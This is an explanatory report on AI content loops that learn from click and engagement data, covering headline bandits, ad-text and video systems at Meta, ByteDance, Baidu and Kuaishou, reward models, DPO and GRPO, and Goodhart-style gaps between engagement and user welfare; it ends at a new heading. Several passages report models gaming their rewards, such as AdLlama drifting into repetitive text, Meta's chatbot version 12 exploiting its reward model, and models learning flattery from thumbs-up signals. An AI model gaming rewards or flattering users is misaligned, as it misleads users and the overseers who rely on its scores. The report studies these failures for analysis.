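Researchers first tested whether a language model could replace headline testing by having models pick the best headline in each past test. Random choice would have been right 33 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was right about 38 per cent of the time with instructions alone and 40 per cent with two worked examples. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model, reached 46.9 per cent after fine-tuning on past tests. People asked in a survey to choose the catchier of two headlines did no better than chance.

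Predictions this weak can improve the start of a test, though they can't replace it. LOLA treats the fine-tuned model's prediction as if it came from 1,000 earlier showings, so a headline with a predicted click rate of 2 per cent starts with 20 imaginary clicks. LOLA then runs a variant of the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, a bandit method that adds an uncertainty bonus to each item's estimated click rate and shows the item with the highest total. The bonus is 0.08 × √(log *t* / *n*), where *t* is the number of showings so far in the whole test and *n* is the number for that headline.

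LOLA calculates this total twice, once from real showings alone and once with the imaginary ones included, and uses the lower result. Suppose the headline predicted at 2 per cent has had 100 of the test's 300 real showings and received 1 click. The real data give a rate of 1 per cent plus a bonus of 1.9 points, or 2.9 per cent. With the imaginary showings included, the rate is 21/1,100, or 1.9 per cent, and the bonus is 0.6 points, so LOLA uses the lower total of 2.5 per cent. If the model's prediction for a headline is much too high, the total from real data will eventually be the lower of the two, and LOLA will stop showing the headline.

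Ye and colleagues compared the methods in simulations that treated each headline's recorded click rate as its true rate. The table gives LOLA's gain in clicks over three alternatives.

| Showings per headline | Over UCB alone | Over the model's prediction alone | Over an A/B test followed by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0% | 0.1% (not significant) | 8.7% |
| 400 | 4.0% | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 5.1% |

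With very little traffic, almost all of the benefit comes from the prediction, but real clicks matter more as traffic grows. A version that used Thompson sampling did worse than the UCB version. Ye and colleagues attribute this to Thompson sampling's known tendency to explore too much.

These gains come from replaying old tests, and the recorded click rates are noisy. The median version in the archive was shown about 3,100 times, so a click rate of 1.5 per cent could be reliably told apart from a higher one only if the higher one was at least about 2.5 per cent. Treating such rates as exact probably exaggerates the differences between headlines and hence the value of finding the best one. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2024) also reported in *Author Correction* that 22 per cent of the archive's tests were probably not properly randomised, because a web cache had served one version at a time.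 The LOLA data cover a period that includes the affected months. Jung and An left those tests out and still found that a model trained on clicks identified the best headline in only about 46 per cent of tests, so there is still a case for testing headlines.

### Live tests at Meta and Baidu

The most detailed live test so far comes from Meta. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) used all the methods above except retraining the language model. The language model wrote five versions of a promotional text, and a scoring model trained on the advertiser's past A/B tests ranked them. The language model then received the ranking, criticised the versions and wrote five more. The scoring model ranked all ten, and people reviewed the top version from each run.

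The main trial compared 40 AI-refined emails with 10 written by people. It reached 5.1 million recipients in three batches. The first batch was split equally among the emails, and Thompson sampling allocated the other two. The best AI-refined email had an open rate 45.1 per cent higher than the best human-written one. In two smaller campaigns, the gains were 46.7 and 36.2 per cent.

The scoring model was poor at predicting which email would do best. The email it ranked first finished 43rd of 50 in the live test, and the actual winner was 19th in its ranking. None of its top ten AI-refined emails beat the best human one, but its top 30 included five of the six that did. The model was therefore useful for narrowing the field, as long as enough emails went on to the live test. In a separate check with an independent scoring model, the first round of revision improved the texts, but the second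 and third lost part of that gain.

The result is stronger evidence for the value of volume and testing than for the language model's skill as a writer. Only 22 of the 50 emails beat the average human-written one. All of the top six were AI-refined, but there were four times as many AI-refined emails as human-written ones, so this would happen about one time in four even if the two groups were equally good. A company that could afford 40 more human-written emails might also have found a better one. The study measured how often emails were opened and does not report whether recipients bought anything.

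Thompson sampling had little effect on which email won, because with so many recipients an equal split would also have found a strong email. Its benefit was sending weak emails to fewer people during the trial. In a simulation based on the trial, with 100,000 recipients, Thompson sampling's average loss compared with always sending the best email was 16 per cent of a typical human-written email's open rate, against 44 per cent for an equal split.

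*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of model-written headlines on a Baidu feed with about 100 million daily users. When the feed directly used headlines from a model that imitated past high-click headlines, the click-through rate fell by 1.5 per cent compared with the original headlines. The rate rose by 1.37 per cent when a bandit algorithm chose among the model's headlines, and by 2.57 per cent with the full system, which also trained the model using a predicted click rate as part of its reward.

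### Why the figures mislead

On a platform, an item's engagement figures depend partly on who the recommender shows it to, but all these methods assume that the figures reflect only the item. Suppose a channel's subscribers click 10 per cent of the time and strangers 2 per cent, whichever of two videos they see. If the recommender shows the first video to 800 subscribers and 200 strangers, it gets 84 clicks. If it shows the second to 200 subscribers and 800 strangers, that video gets 36. The loop would record a click rate more than twice as high for the first video, even though each group is equally likely to click on either one.

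Such imbalances are common in advertising tests. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, examined 181,890 A/B tests on Meta's platforms. Meta assigns users to the versions at random, but its delivery system then decides which of them see the advertisement. In 22 per cent of comparisons of audience characteristics, the people who saw the two versions differed by more than a fifth of a standard deviation. Differences that large appeared in 0.16 per cent of comparisons when tests compared people eligible to see an advertisement with a group barred from it.

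The team, most of whom work for Meta, argue that this is useful to advertisers, who want to know how an advertisement will perform with the targeting it will really get. The same argument holds for a content loop designed only to get more clicks from the current recommender. It fails once the loop turns the result into a general rule such as "open with a warning", because the rule may only reflect who the recommender showed each version to. Matching the versions' budgets, targeting and placement reduces the imbalance between their audiences. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) describes an experiment in which the researchers also set the platform to maximise reach instead of engagement, so that early reactions would have less influence on who saw each version later.

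An early lead gained by chance can also grow. Two videos with the same true click rate of 5 per cent will differ by five or more clicks after 100 showings each about one time in seven. If the recommender then shows the leader 10,000 more times and the other video 200 more times, their click rates will probably converge, but the leader will end with far more views, likes and comments. A loop that ranks posts by totals will then base new posts on a lead that came from chance. Ranking by rates is safer, though rates also depend on which viewers the recommender showed each video to.

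Results also arrive at different speeds. YouTube notes that a video's early viewers are more likely to know the channel already, while later ones often don't. A loop that measures each post after a day therefore mostly picks up what regular viewers like, and it favours posts that attract attention quickly. If it compares a day-old post with a week-old one, a difference in age can look like a difference in quality. Waiting longer helps, but news may be stale within a day or two. Lee and colleagues doubt that their method would suit purchases, because these can take so long.

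Some of the audience may be bots. If an item is shown 1,000 times, twenty automated clicks raise its click rate from 2 per cent to 4 per cent, an increase that a small operator would take as evidence that people prefer the item. More data reduces random error but doesn't correct the bias from bots. If bots keep favouring one type of item, a bandit algorithm will show that type more often, and its calculated confidence in that choice will rise.

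## What happens when the models themselves are trained on clicks?

Almost every method described so far leaves the writing model unchanged. A bandit algorithm can stop showing a weak headline, but the model that wrote it is still just as likely to write another like it. Training on performance data changes the model's weights, so its first drafts are more likely to resemble text that performed well before.

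An operator who picks the best of 100 drafts has to generate 100 drafts every time. A model trained on clicks has learned a preference for the kinds of drafts that get clicked, and can apply it to products that weren't in its training data. The preference also becomes harder to inspect. The operator of the AI Factory could open its strategy file, read a rule and override it, but a trained model doesn't store a preference such as "open with a warning" as a readable rule.

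### From pairs of items to a new model

Most published systems follow a method that developers first used to train chatbots on human ratings. It starts with pairs of items that were made for the same brief, *x*, but got different click rates. The item with the higher rate is *y*⁺ and the other is *y*⁻.

A reward model then learns to give each item a score, *r*(*x*, *y*). The Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952, turns two scores into the probability that one item beats the other:

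*P*(*y*₁ beats *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Equal scores give 50 per cent, a lead of 0.4 gives about 60 per cent, and a lead of 2 gives 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the average of this loss over all pairs as small as possible:

−log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

The loss is close to zero when the model scores the true winner well above the loser, and large when it scores the winner well below. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds equally to both cancels out. For example, a restaurant's advertisement may get more clicks than an estate agent's regardless of wording, but comparing two texts for the same restaurant removes that advantage.

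In the last step, the language model writes new items, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) makes high-scoring items more likely. The training maximises

average of *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × KL(π, π₀)

π is the model in training and π₀ is a copy from before this step. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)] over the texts that π writes. It is zero when the two models are identical, and it grows as π becomes more likely to write texts that π₀ would rarely have written. The number *β* sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. Without the penalty, the model would tend to learn to write odd texts that score well only because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data.

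The best possible model, π*, is the old model with each text's probability multiplied by exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective is −*β* × KL(π, π*) plus a constant. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest there.

Suppose the gardening channel's model opens 90 per cent of its scripts with a question and 10 per cent with a warning, and that warnings win 60 per cent of comparisons. The warning's score is then higher by about 0.405. With *β* at 1, the trained model would open with a warning 14 per cent of the time. With *β* at 0.2 the share is 46 per cent, and with *β* at 0.05 it is 99.7 per cent. A mild audience preference can therefore lead the model to open with a warning almost every time, depending on the value of *β*, which the audience does not choose.

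Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for π* gives the score as *β* × log(π*/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the brief. That term cancels when two items share a brief, so developers can put the language model's own probabilities directly into the Bradley-Terry loss.

### Seven million pairs of advertisements

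Meta's Text Generation tool suggests rewordings of an advertiser's text. Early versions imitated examples from a larger model and, later, from hired writers as well. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a version that Meta trained on clicks.

The training pairs came from an older tool that let advertisers run several of their own texts with the same image, title and targeting. Jiang and colleagues kept texts that had been shown at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs that differed only in the main text. The resulting reward model picked the better text in about 57 per cent of pairs not used in training. A model that predicted each text's click rate directly was worse at ranking similar texts. They then applied reinforcement learning to a small language model with 7 billion weights, using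 the objective above. They added a penalty for length because the model tended to write longer and longer text.

For ten weeks from February 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to either AdLlama or the imitation model. The advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations. Click-through rates were 6.7 per cent higher with AdLlama (*p* = 0.0296), at roughly 3.3 per cent compared with 3.1 per cent. The standard error implies a 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase from under 1 to about 13 per cent, so the test is stronger evidence that AdLlama raised click-through rates than of how much it raised them.

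Advertisers could still ignore, edit or select the suggestions, with up to five texts for each advertisement. Those with AdLlama created 18.5 per cent more variations, 19.9 on average against 16.8, but did not create more advertisements. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. The additional variations also gave Meta's delivery system more versions to choose from, so some of the extra clicks may have come from that choice instead of from better writing.

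AdLlama learned from old advertisements written by people, not from the results of its own texts. Jiang and colleagues suggest adding those results in repeated rounds of training, which would let the model follow new trends or produce formats absent from the old data.

### A loop that makes video

The pairs of texts behind AdLlama had the same targeting but not necessarily the same viewers, because Meta's delivery system decided who saw each text. *AgenticGen* (Bu, Song and colleagues, 2026), the fullest published account of a content loop for video, avoids most of this problem. It describes a system built at ByteDance that makes advertisements for TikTok.

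A reasoning model that can interpret video receives a product's description, the advertiser's footage and data on how that footage has performed. It first picks strategies from a catalogue of more than a dozen. If an existing video already does well, the model may only change the music or strengthen the closing call to buy. If the footage is poor, it may generate new clips that follow the storyline of a successful advertisement and mix them with the old ones. Rules exclude unworkable choices, such as replacing the music under footage that contains singing. The model then writes a structured draft with fields for captions, music, the order of clips or a full storyboard. A video generator and editing tools carry out the draft. Only the reasoning model is trained on clicks, so the video generator does not change.

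To collect feedback, ByteDance reserves a pool of traffic that bypasses the usual ranking. The system makes 12 videos for a product, and the delivery software picks among them at random for each user. Only videos shown at least 1,000 times count. The videos with the highest and lowest click-through rates in each group form a pair, and a month of logs yielded a million pairs. The reward model trained on these pairs was right on 60.85 per cent of held-out pairs, compared with 52.92 per cent for one that judged each video alone. Its accuracy was 56.55 per cent with only the pictures, and rose to 60.85 per cent with the addition of sound, a written storyline and details such as the opening hook.

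A video may succeed because of its strategy or its draft, so Bu and colleagues varied one at a time. In some groups the model tried different strategies and wrote each draft as predictably as it could, while in others the strategy stayed fixed and the drafts varied. Each arrangement produced 50,000 pairs for DPO.

After DPO came a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model gives eight answers to the same brief and learns from how each compares with the group:

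advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Half of the reward for strategies reflects how well each strategy has done across all products, and the other half measures overlap with the winning set for the product at hand. If the winning set was new music, an opening hook and a stronger call to buy, then choosing only new music and a hook would score 2/3 for overlap. The reward for drafts combines the score from the model trained on clicks, weighted 0.6, with a quality score, weighted 0.4. A draft that the tools can't execute gets zero.

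In a live test on TikTok, this training raised click-through rates by 2.72 per cent and conversions per click by 2.63 per cent over the supervised version, which had only learned to imitate a larger model. Advertiser value, which weights each conversion by the advertiser's bid, rose by 9.61 per cent. The gains in clicks and conversions together explain a rise of only about 5.4 per cent. Bu and colleagues think the rest came from advertisements with higher bids, which often have better footage for the system to work with. They report no margins of error. The test also used the reserved traffic, where videos got equal exposure, so it does not show how they would do under TikTok's normal ranking.

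A loop can also respond to its audience without training on clicks. *MAPS* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, that makes a separate advertisement for each user. The team trained its scriptwriting model on fixed rules and on other language models' scores for how well a script suited the user's profile and how accurately it described the product. After each showing, another model attributes a weak response to either a wrong profile or a poor script, and sends back a small written revision.

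In a live test, click-through rates rose by 2.87 per cent, conversions by 2.74 per cent and revenue per user by 9.85 per cent. But the system used for comparison chose from a fixed stock of advertisements, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from the feedback and how much from making a new advertisement for each person.

### Clicks against quality standards

Bu and colleagues added the quality score because a video can attract clicks while being clickbait or having obvious visual faults. In-house advertising experts wrote the quality standards, which cover the script, pictures, captions and stickers, and sound. Under these standards, a video should fit the platform's native style, grab attention, be logically coherent, be consistent with the product and be visually harmonious. Three people compared each pair of videos, and the data for the quality model included only the 10,000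 pairs on which all three agreed.

This model agreed with the human judges on 69.5 per cent of held-out pairs but picked the video with more clicks only 53.3 per cent of the time. The experts' judgements of quality are therefore only weakly related to clicks, at least among advertisements that this system makes.

The next comparison shows the results of training for one, the other or both. Each figure is the share of videos that a scoring model rated above the supervised version's video for the same brief.

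| Training | Preferred on predicted clicks | Preferred on quality |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 54.18% | 49.48% |
| DPO, then GRPO on predicted clicks | 61.04% | 51.74% |
| DPO, then GRPO on quality | 50.78% | 60.24% |
| DPO, then GRPO on both | 60.52% | 55.86% |

Training for clicks improved the videos only slightly by the quality standards, and training for quality had almost no effect on predicted clicks. Training for a weighted mix of both kept nearly all of the gain in predicted clicks and more than half of the gain in quality. This suggests that a developer can often improve quality somewhat while giving up few clicks, provided that someone has written the standards down and trained a model to apply them.

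The figures come from the same two scoring models that supplied the rewards, so they partly measure how well the training optimised for those models' scores. Bu and colleagues do not report a separate rate of clickbait. Their closest criterion to a test of honesty is consistency with the product, and they also score videos higher for grabbing attention, so a higher quality score does not necessarily mean less clickbait.

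### Why weak reward models still pay

A judge that picks the better of two advertisements 57 per cent of the time would be nearly useless for a single choice, but a platform makes millions of such choices and needs only a small average advantage. If the judge's scores and the true click rates both follow a bell curve, 57 per cent accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22 between them. The highest-scoring of ten drafts would then be, on average, about a third of a standard deviation better than the average draft. If true click rates average 3 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the chosen drafts would average 3.1 per cent, which adds a million clicks per billion showings.

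Measured accuracy also understates how good the reward models are, because chance decides some of the labels. If all 12 videos in one of ByteDance's groups had a true click rate of 3 per cent, the highest observed rate after 1,000 showings each would still be about 3.9 per cent, and the lowest about 2.1 per cent. Even a perfect model could not predict which videos would get those rates.

The data is the hardest part to get. ByteDance's million pairs represent at least 2 billion showings if no video appears in more than one pair. The gardening channel, which produces one such pair a day, would need more than 2,700 years to collect as many. Small operators are therefore more likely to use a model that a platform has trained, as the advertisers with AdLlama did, than to train their own.

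The argument for weak reward models assumes that their errors are scattered enough to average out. Systematic errors don't average out, and stronger optimization leads the language model to exploit them more. During AdLlama's training, the reward kept rising after the text had started to become irrelevant or repetitive. Jiang and colleagues therefore used an earlier version of the model, which they chose using a small number of human comparisons and a second reward model trained on different data.

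### Fifteen rounds of training for engagement

The longest published record of such training concerns chatbots rather than advertisements. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Conversations with each version supplied data for the next. Meta tested eight versions after the public launch in July 2024, and seven increased both how regularly people used the characters and how much those users engaged with them. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in regularity and 19.4 per cent in amount of engagement.

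Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies above the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, the highest figure in the series, but the amount of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent and regularity barely changed. A reward model trained on conversations with Meta's own testers scored version 12 higher only 43.7 per cent of the time. Version 12 had learned to raise its score from the first reward model in ways that neither raised its score from the second nor pleased users, and one symptom was a surge in emojis. Nie and colleagues now treat a win rate above 65 per cent as a warning.

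The reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on annotations up to September 2024 ranked 72.5 per cent of that month's pairs correctly, but only 57.2 per cent of October's. Such a loop needs a steady supply of new judgements, because both the conversations and the chatbot keep changing.

Nie and colleagues decided against using users' reactions as a direct reward. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so a model trained on those reactions learned to favour flattery. People also seldom gave a thumbs-up to clarifying questions, which taught the model to prefer long answers. Meta relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators and used the reactions only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate, a safeguard that an operator who trains directly on likes doesn't have.

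### Learning to match the audience's opinion

Advertising tests reveal little about opinions, because shoppers' politics rarely affect whether they click on an ad for shoes. In *Engagement-Driven Content Generation with Large Language Models*, Coppolillo, Cinus and colleagues (2025) studied opinions in a simulated network, which let them train a model for engagement without posting anything to real people.

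Each simulated user has an opinion between 0 and 1 and a set of followers. A classifier gives each new post a leaning on the same scale. A user who sees the post engages with it if the leaning is within 0.2 of their own opinion, and the user's followers then see it too. The process continues until nobody new engages. The model's reward is

√(readability score × number of users who engaged)

If five users with opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.9 all see every post, a post with a leaning of 0.8 engages one of them and a post with a leaning of 0.2 engages four. The language model is not given these opinions. It receives an opening such as "Cats are the most", completes it, and gets the reward.

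Gemma-2B, a small open model, tended to write positive posts at first. It reached high engagement quickly when most users held positive opinions. When most were negative, it took longer but learned to write negative posts. It usually learned faster from a well-connected starting point in the network. Models that had not been trained on engagement, including the much larger ChatGPT-4o and a 70-billion-parameter Llama, did about as well with positive audiences and far worse with others. They received the same opening words and no information about the audience, so the comparison measures the value of feedback more than the models' writing ability.

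Coppolillo and colleagues also used two real networks from X, with users' opinions estimated from their retweets before the 2016 Brexit and Italian constitutional referendums. On the full Brexit network, training drifted towards the users on the positive side, so they trained the model separately on the Leave and Remain communities. The model adapted to each. In the simulation, its Leave text engaged 2,799 of the 7,589 users, compared with 2,700 for a real Leave tweet. Its Remain text engaged 2,422, compared with 3,739 for a real Remain tweet.

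The result follows largely from the experiment's rules. If users engage only with posts close to their own views, the best post is one that matches the views of as many reachable users as possible. The experiment shows that a small model can find that post from a single number, without being told to agree with anyone. Barnes had predicted a similar outcome for assistants shaped by user feedback. On real platforms, people also share posts that outrage them, so a loop trained there might learn to provoke its audience instead.

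The measure of opinion is also crude. The classifier labels text by whether it sounds positive or negative, so warm words about Brexit count as support for Leave. The Leave text called Brexit "the most significant turning point in the UK's history" and invited readers on a "historical journey", but neither phrase makes much of a case for leaving. The simulated users also could not change their minds. Among the most popular Brexit tweets, predicted engagement rose with actual retweets, although the simulation overestimated engagement. Coppolillo and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the method to automate influence campaigns, and propose rewarding a model for reducing polarisation instead.

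### What the tests left out

A click shows that an advertisement drew someone's attention, and a conversion shows that it led to a purchase or another action the advertiser wanted. Neither shows whether the buyer understood the offer or was still happy with it a month later. The AdLlama test recorded clicks and the number of ad variations, and the tests at TikTok and Kuaishou also recorded conversions and money. Meta's chatbot team also tracked unnecessary refusals, preachy replies and failures to follow instructions, but did not report whether users benefited from the extra time they spent chatting. None of the live tests reported how many people felt misled, regretted a purchase or asked for a refund, so a model could have improved every published figure while making all three more common.

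*Interactor* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a partial exception on deception. It trains a model to write the descriptions under search advertisements at Baidu, the Chinese search company. The reward combines a predicted click rate with two checks by a language model. The prediction comes from a model that Baidu updates daily with new clicks. The language model checks whether the description includes knowledge relevant to the search and whether the advertiser's own page supports every claim. If a draft fails, the checker outputs a reason and the writing model tries again. In one case, the checker flagged an offer of free shipping on electric pianos that did not appear on the advertiser's page.

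Another language model, using the same criteria, judged 87.2 per cent of the final descriptions faithful to the advertiser's page. Two earlier methods that trained for both clicks and quality reached 63.4 and 72.4 per cent. A version with the same rewards but no chance to revise reached 72.6 per cent, so the explanations seem to have mattered more than the rewards alone. The final revision raised faithfulness from 79.8 to 87.2 per cent and lowered the predicted click rate only from 12.5 to 12.4 per cent. Wei and colleagues attribute the small drop to the removal of attractive claims that the page did not support.

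In a live test with more than 60 million showings, advertising revenue rose by 0.74 per cent. Baidu has used the system for most of its search advertising traffic since late May 2026. About one description in eight still failed the faithfulness check, though Baidu filters descriptions again before showing them. The check compares a description only with the advertiser's page, so it would pass a false claim that also appears on the page.

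## What does such a loop optimise, and how does that differ from what people want?

A content loop optimises whatever its selection rule compares, which is usually a figure that the platform supplies. That figure can differ from what the operator wants, such as sales, and from the score that the recommender uses to rank posts, which may give weight to watch time. It can also differ from viewers' own judgement, if they thought about it afterwards, of which videos were worth their time.

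Suppose the operator of the gardening channel sells an online course and publishes four videos about curling tomato leaves. Each gets 1,000 showings, with these invented results:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Courses sold | Viewers glad they watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your tap water is killing your tomatoes" | 90 | 60 | 0 | 15% |
| A long, soothing repotting montage | 40 | 240 | 1 | 40% |
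| A demonstration that ends by offering the course | 45 | 90 | 6 | 60% |
| A plain answer in 40 seconds | 50 | 30 | 1 | 90% |

A loop that compares clicks will keep the first video, which sold nothing and pleased few of its viewers. If the recommender ranks by watch time, it will soon show the montage more than the warning, and the loop's clicks will fall with no record of the reason. Switching the metric to minutes or sales would change the winner, but the plain answer wins only in the last column, which requires a survey to fill in. These measures can also differ widely in practice. In ByteDance's advertising system, a model trained on experts' quality judgements picked the video with more clicks only slightly more often than chance.

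A metric of this kind is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a proxy becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) uses the example of YouTube, whose recommender once gave weight to clicks. While nobody is chasing clicks, a video that many people click on is probably one that many people want. Once clicks bring recommendations, creators can get more clicks by improving their videos or by making titles and thumbnails more sensational, and the second takes much less effort. Clicks then rise faster than quality, so a high count becomes weaker evidence of a good video.

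More data would reduce the winner's curse but wouldn't solve this problem, because a sensational thumbnail really does attract clicks, even after a million showings.

### Chips and salad

Even a platform that tried only to make its users happy could misjudge what they want by relying on what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. Refilling it would probably have been right if the bowl had held salad.

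Their model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability *p*. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the content's moreishness. The reflective self, whose preferences the model treats as the user's real ones, gets an average value *v* from each item while it is interested, and stays interested after each item with probability *q*. Every item also costs the user *W*, the value of whatever else they could be doing. When the reflective self has had enough, it can leave only if the impulsive self has also lost interest. This gives

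expected items per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The first term in each line covers the items the user wanted, and the second covers those they watched after they wanted to stop. A user who expects the net benefit to be negative doesn't use the platform.

Take *v* = 1.5, *W* = 1 and, to begin with, *q* = 0.8:

| Content | Items per session | Net benefit |
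|---|---|---|
| No moreishness (*p* = 0) | 5 | 2.5 |
| Some moreishness (*p* = 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |
| As much as the user will bear (*p* = 0.714) | 7.5 | 0 |
| No moreishness, longer interest (*q* = 0.867) | 7.5 | 3.75 |

The last two rows have the same session length, so an operator who sees only session lengths can't tell the user who gains most from the one who gains nothing. If moreishness rises any further, the user quits, and sessions drop from 7.5 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness can change, sessions are longest exactly where the user's benefit reaches zero.

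Moreish content is often also more enjoyable. If *v* rises by 0.8 for each unit of *p* in the same example, the user's benefit peaks at 3.5, when *p* = 0.5 and a session lasts six items. Session length keeps growing until *p* is about 0.86, where the user watches nearly 11 items and again gains nothing. Up to *p* = 0.5, engagement is a good guide to what the user wants. A loop that keeps every change that lengthens sessions would continue past that point, because its data don't show where the benefit peaks.

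In the model, engagement can be trusted when users have no impulsive self and content varies only in quality, because longer sessions then mean happier users. The model also rests on an optimistic assumption that users know, on average, how much time a visit will take. People who underestimate how long they'll stay would keep coming back even when visits left them worse off.

### When clickbait and quality rise together

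Kleinberg and colleagues consider a single platform choosing content, whereas Immorlica and colleagues study creators who compete for a place in its recommendations. Each creator decides how much to spend on quality and how much on "gaming tricks" such as clickbait. In their simplest version,

engagement = quality + tricks

creator's cost = quality + *γ* × tricks

viewer's benefit = quality − tricks/*t* + *α*

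Here *γ*, which is less than 1, is the cost of a trick relative to an equal amount of quality, *t* is the viewer's tolerance for tricks, and *α* is the benefit of a video made with no effort. The recommender shows the viewer the most engaging video whose benefit is at least zero, and the creator who wins the viewer gets a prize worth 1.

Suppose tricks are free and *t* and *α* are both 1. A video of zero quality can carry 1 unit of tricks before viewers refuse it, so its engagement is at most 1. A video with a quality of 0.5 can carry 1.5 units, so its engagement can reach 2. Better videos can therefore get more engagement, but partly because viewers put up with more clickbait when the material is good. Competing creators add tricks up to the limit, so better videos also have more sensational thumbnails, and viewers get zero benefit from every video.

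If the platform in this example had recommended videos at random, creators would have put no effort into either quality or tricks, and viewers' benefit would have been 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers are alike and *α* is positive, ranking by engagement always leaves them worse off than random recommendation does. When there are two kinds of viewer, either method can be better for viewers.

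The results for quality are more favourable to ranking by engagement. If viewers are alike and tricks cost nothing, the content people watch has the same average quality as it would if the platform could rank by quality directly. Oddly, making tricks more expensive lowers that average. When tricks are free, a creator might spend the whole value of the prize on quality. At *γ* = 0.5, a video of quality *w* needs *w* + 1 units of tricks to compete, so the prize covers a quality of only one third.

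Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms may do well to publish their ranking rules, so that creators waste less effort working out how to game them. A content loop can find much of the same information with little effort by testing. By this reasoning, loops could raise the quality of what people watch without making viewers better off.

That conclusion depends on viewers being alike. When their tolerance for tricks varies widely, each creator aims at one group, and a small group brings too little engagement to justify much investment in quality. In one example with *N* groups, the average quality people consume is at most 1/*N* under engagement ranking, compared with two thirds under quality ranking. With enough groups, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, because it changes what creators make.

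All these results also assume that viewers can judge an item correctly before they accept it. When a thumbnail is misleading, they can't, and the platform counts the click before they find out they were misled.

### Twitter's ranking and its users' wishes

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter, now X, to find out whether people want what an engagement ranking gives them. At the time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether a user would reply, retweet, linger and so on. Over two weeks in February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for them. The team also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed, as a baseline for measuring what the algorithm added to people's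 own choice of whom to follow.

Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each one, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The table shows the difference in ratings between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
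| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets the algorithm chose were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations, and left readers feeling worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations. One prediction that Milli and colleagues had published in advance failed. They expected the algorithm's choices to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms want people to return. Readers reported more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety.

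The audit gives the clearest evidence here that an engagement ranking can conflict with what its users say they want, though the conflict was confined to politics. Overall, people slightly preferred what the algorithm chose. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general. The survey also captured each feed at only one moment, so it couldn't detect whether years of such ranking had already changed what people post, which would have made the two feeds more alike.

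Immorlica and colleagues used the same data to test their prediction that tricks and quality go together. They treated the anger of a tweet's author as the trick and the tweet's number of likes as its quality, and found weak positive correlations of 0.13 in the algorithm's feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. But likes are a poor measure of quality because they are a form of engagement, so the correlations could mean only that anger attracts likes.

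### More comments, worse discussions

Generative tools can create the same gap between activity and value without a ranking algorithm. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into discussion groups of five on a site built for the study. Each group spent ten minutes on each of three topics: cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI help, and each of the others had one of four tools: open-ended chat, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

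All four tools made comments longer. With the chat assistant, the average rose from about 19 words to 29. The conversation starters also spread participation more evenly and made a comment more likely to get a reply. Most people who had a tool said they would use it on a real platform.

None of the four tools improved readers' opinion of the discussion, and all of them led to more dislikes. People in groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters found the comments less informative and lower in quality than people in groups without AI did. Every tool except the ready-made replies also lowered participants' ratings of the replies they received.

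This experiment wasn't a content loop, because nothing in it learned from the figures. But a loop that scored these tools by comment length or by the chance of a reply would have kept the conversation starters. A loop that added up all reactions would have counted the extra dislikes in the tools' favour.

### Changing the audience

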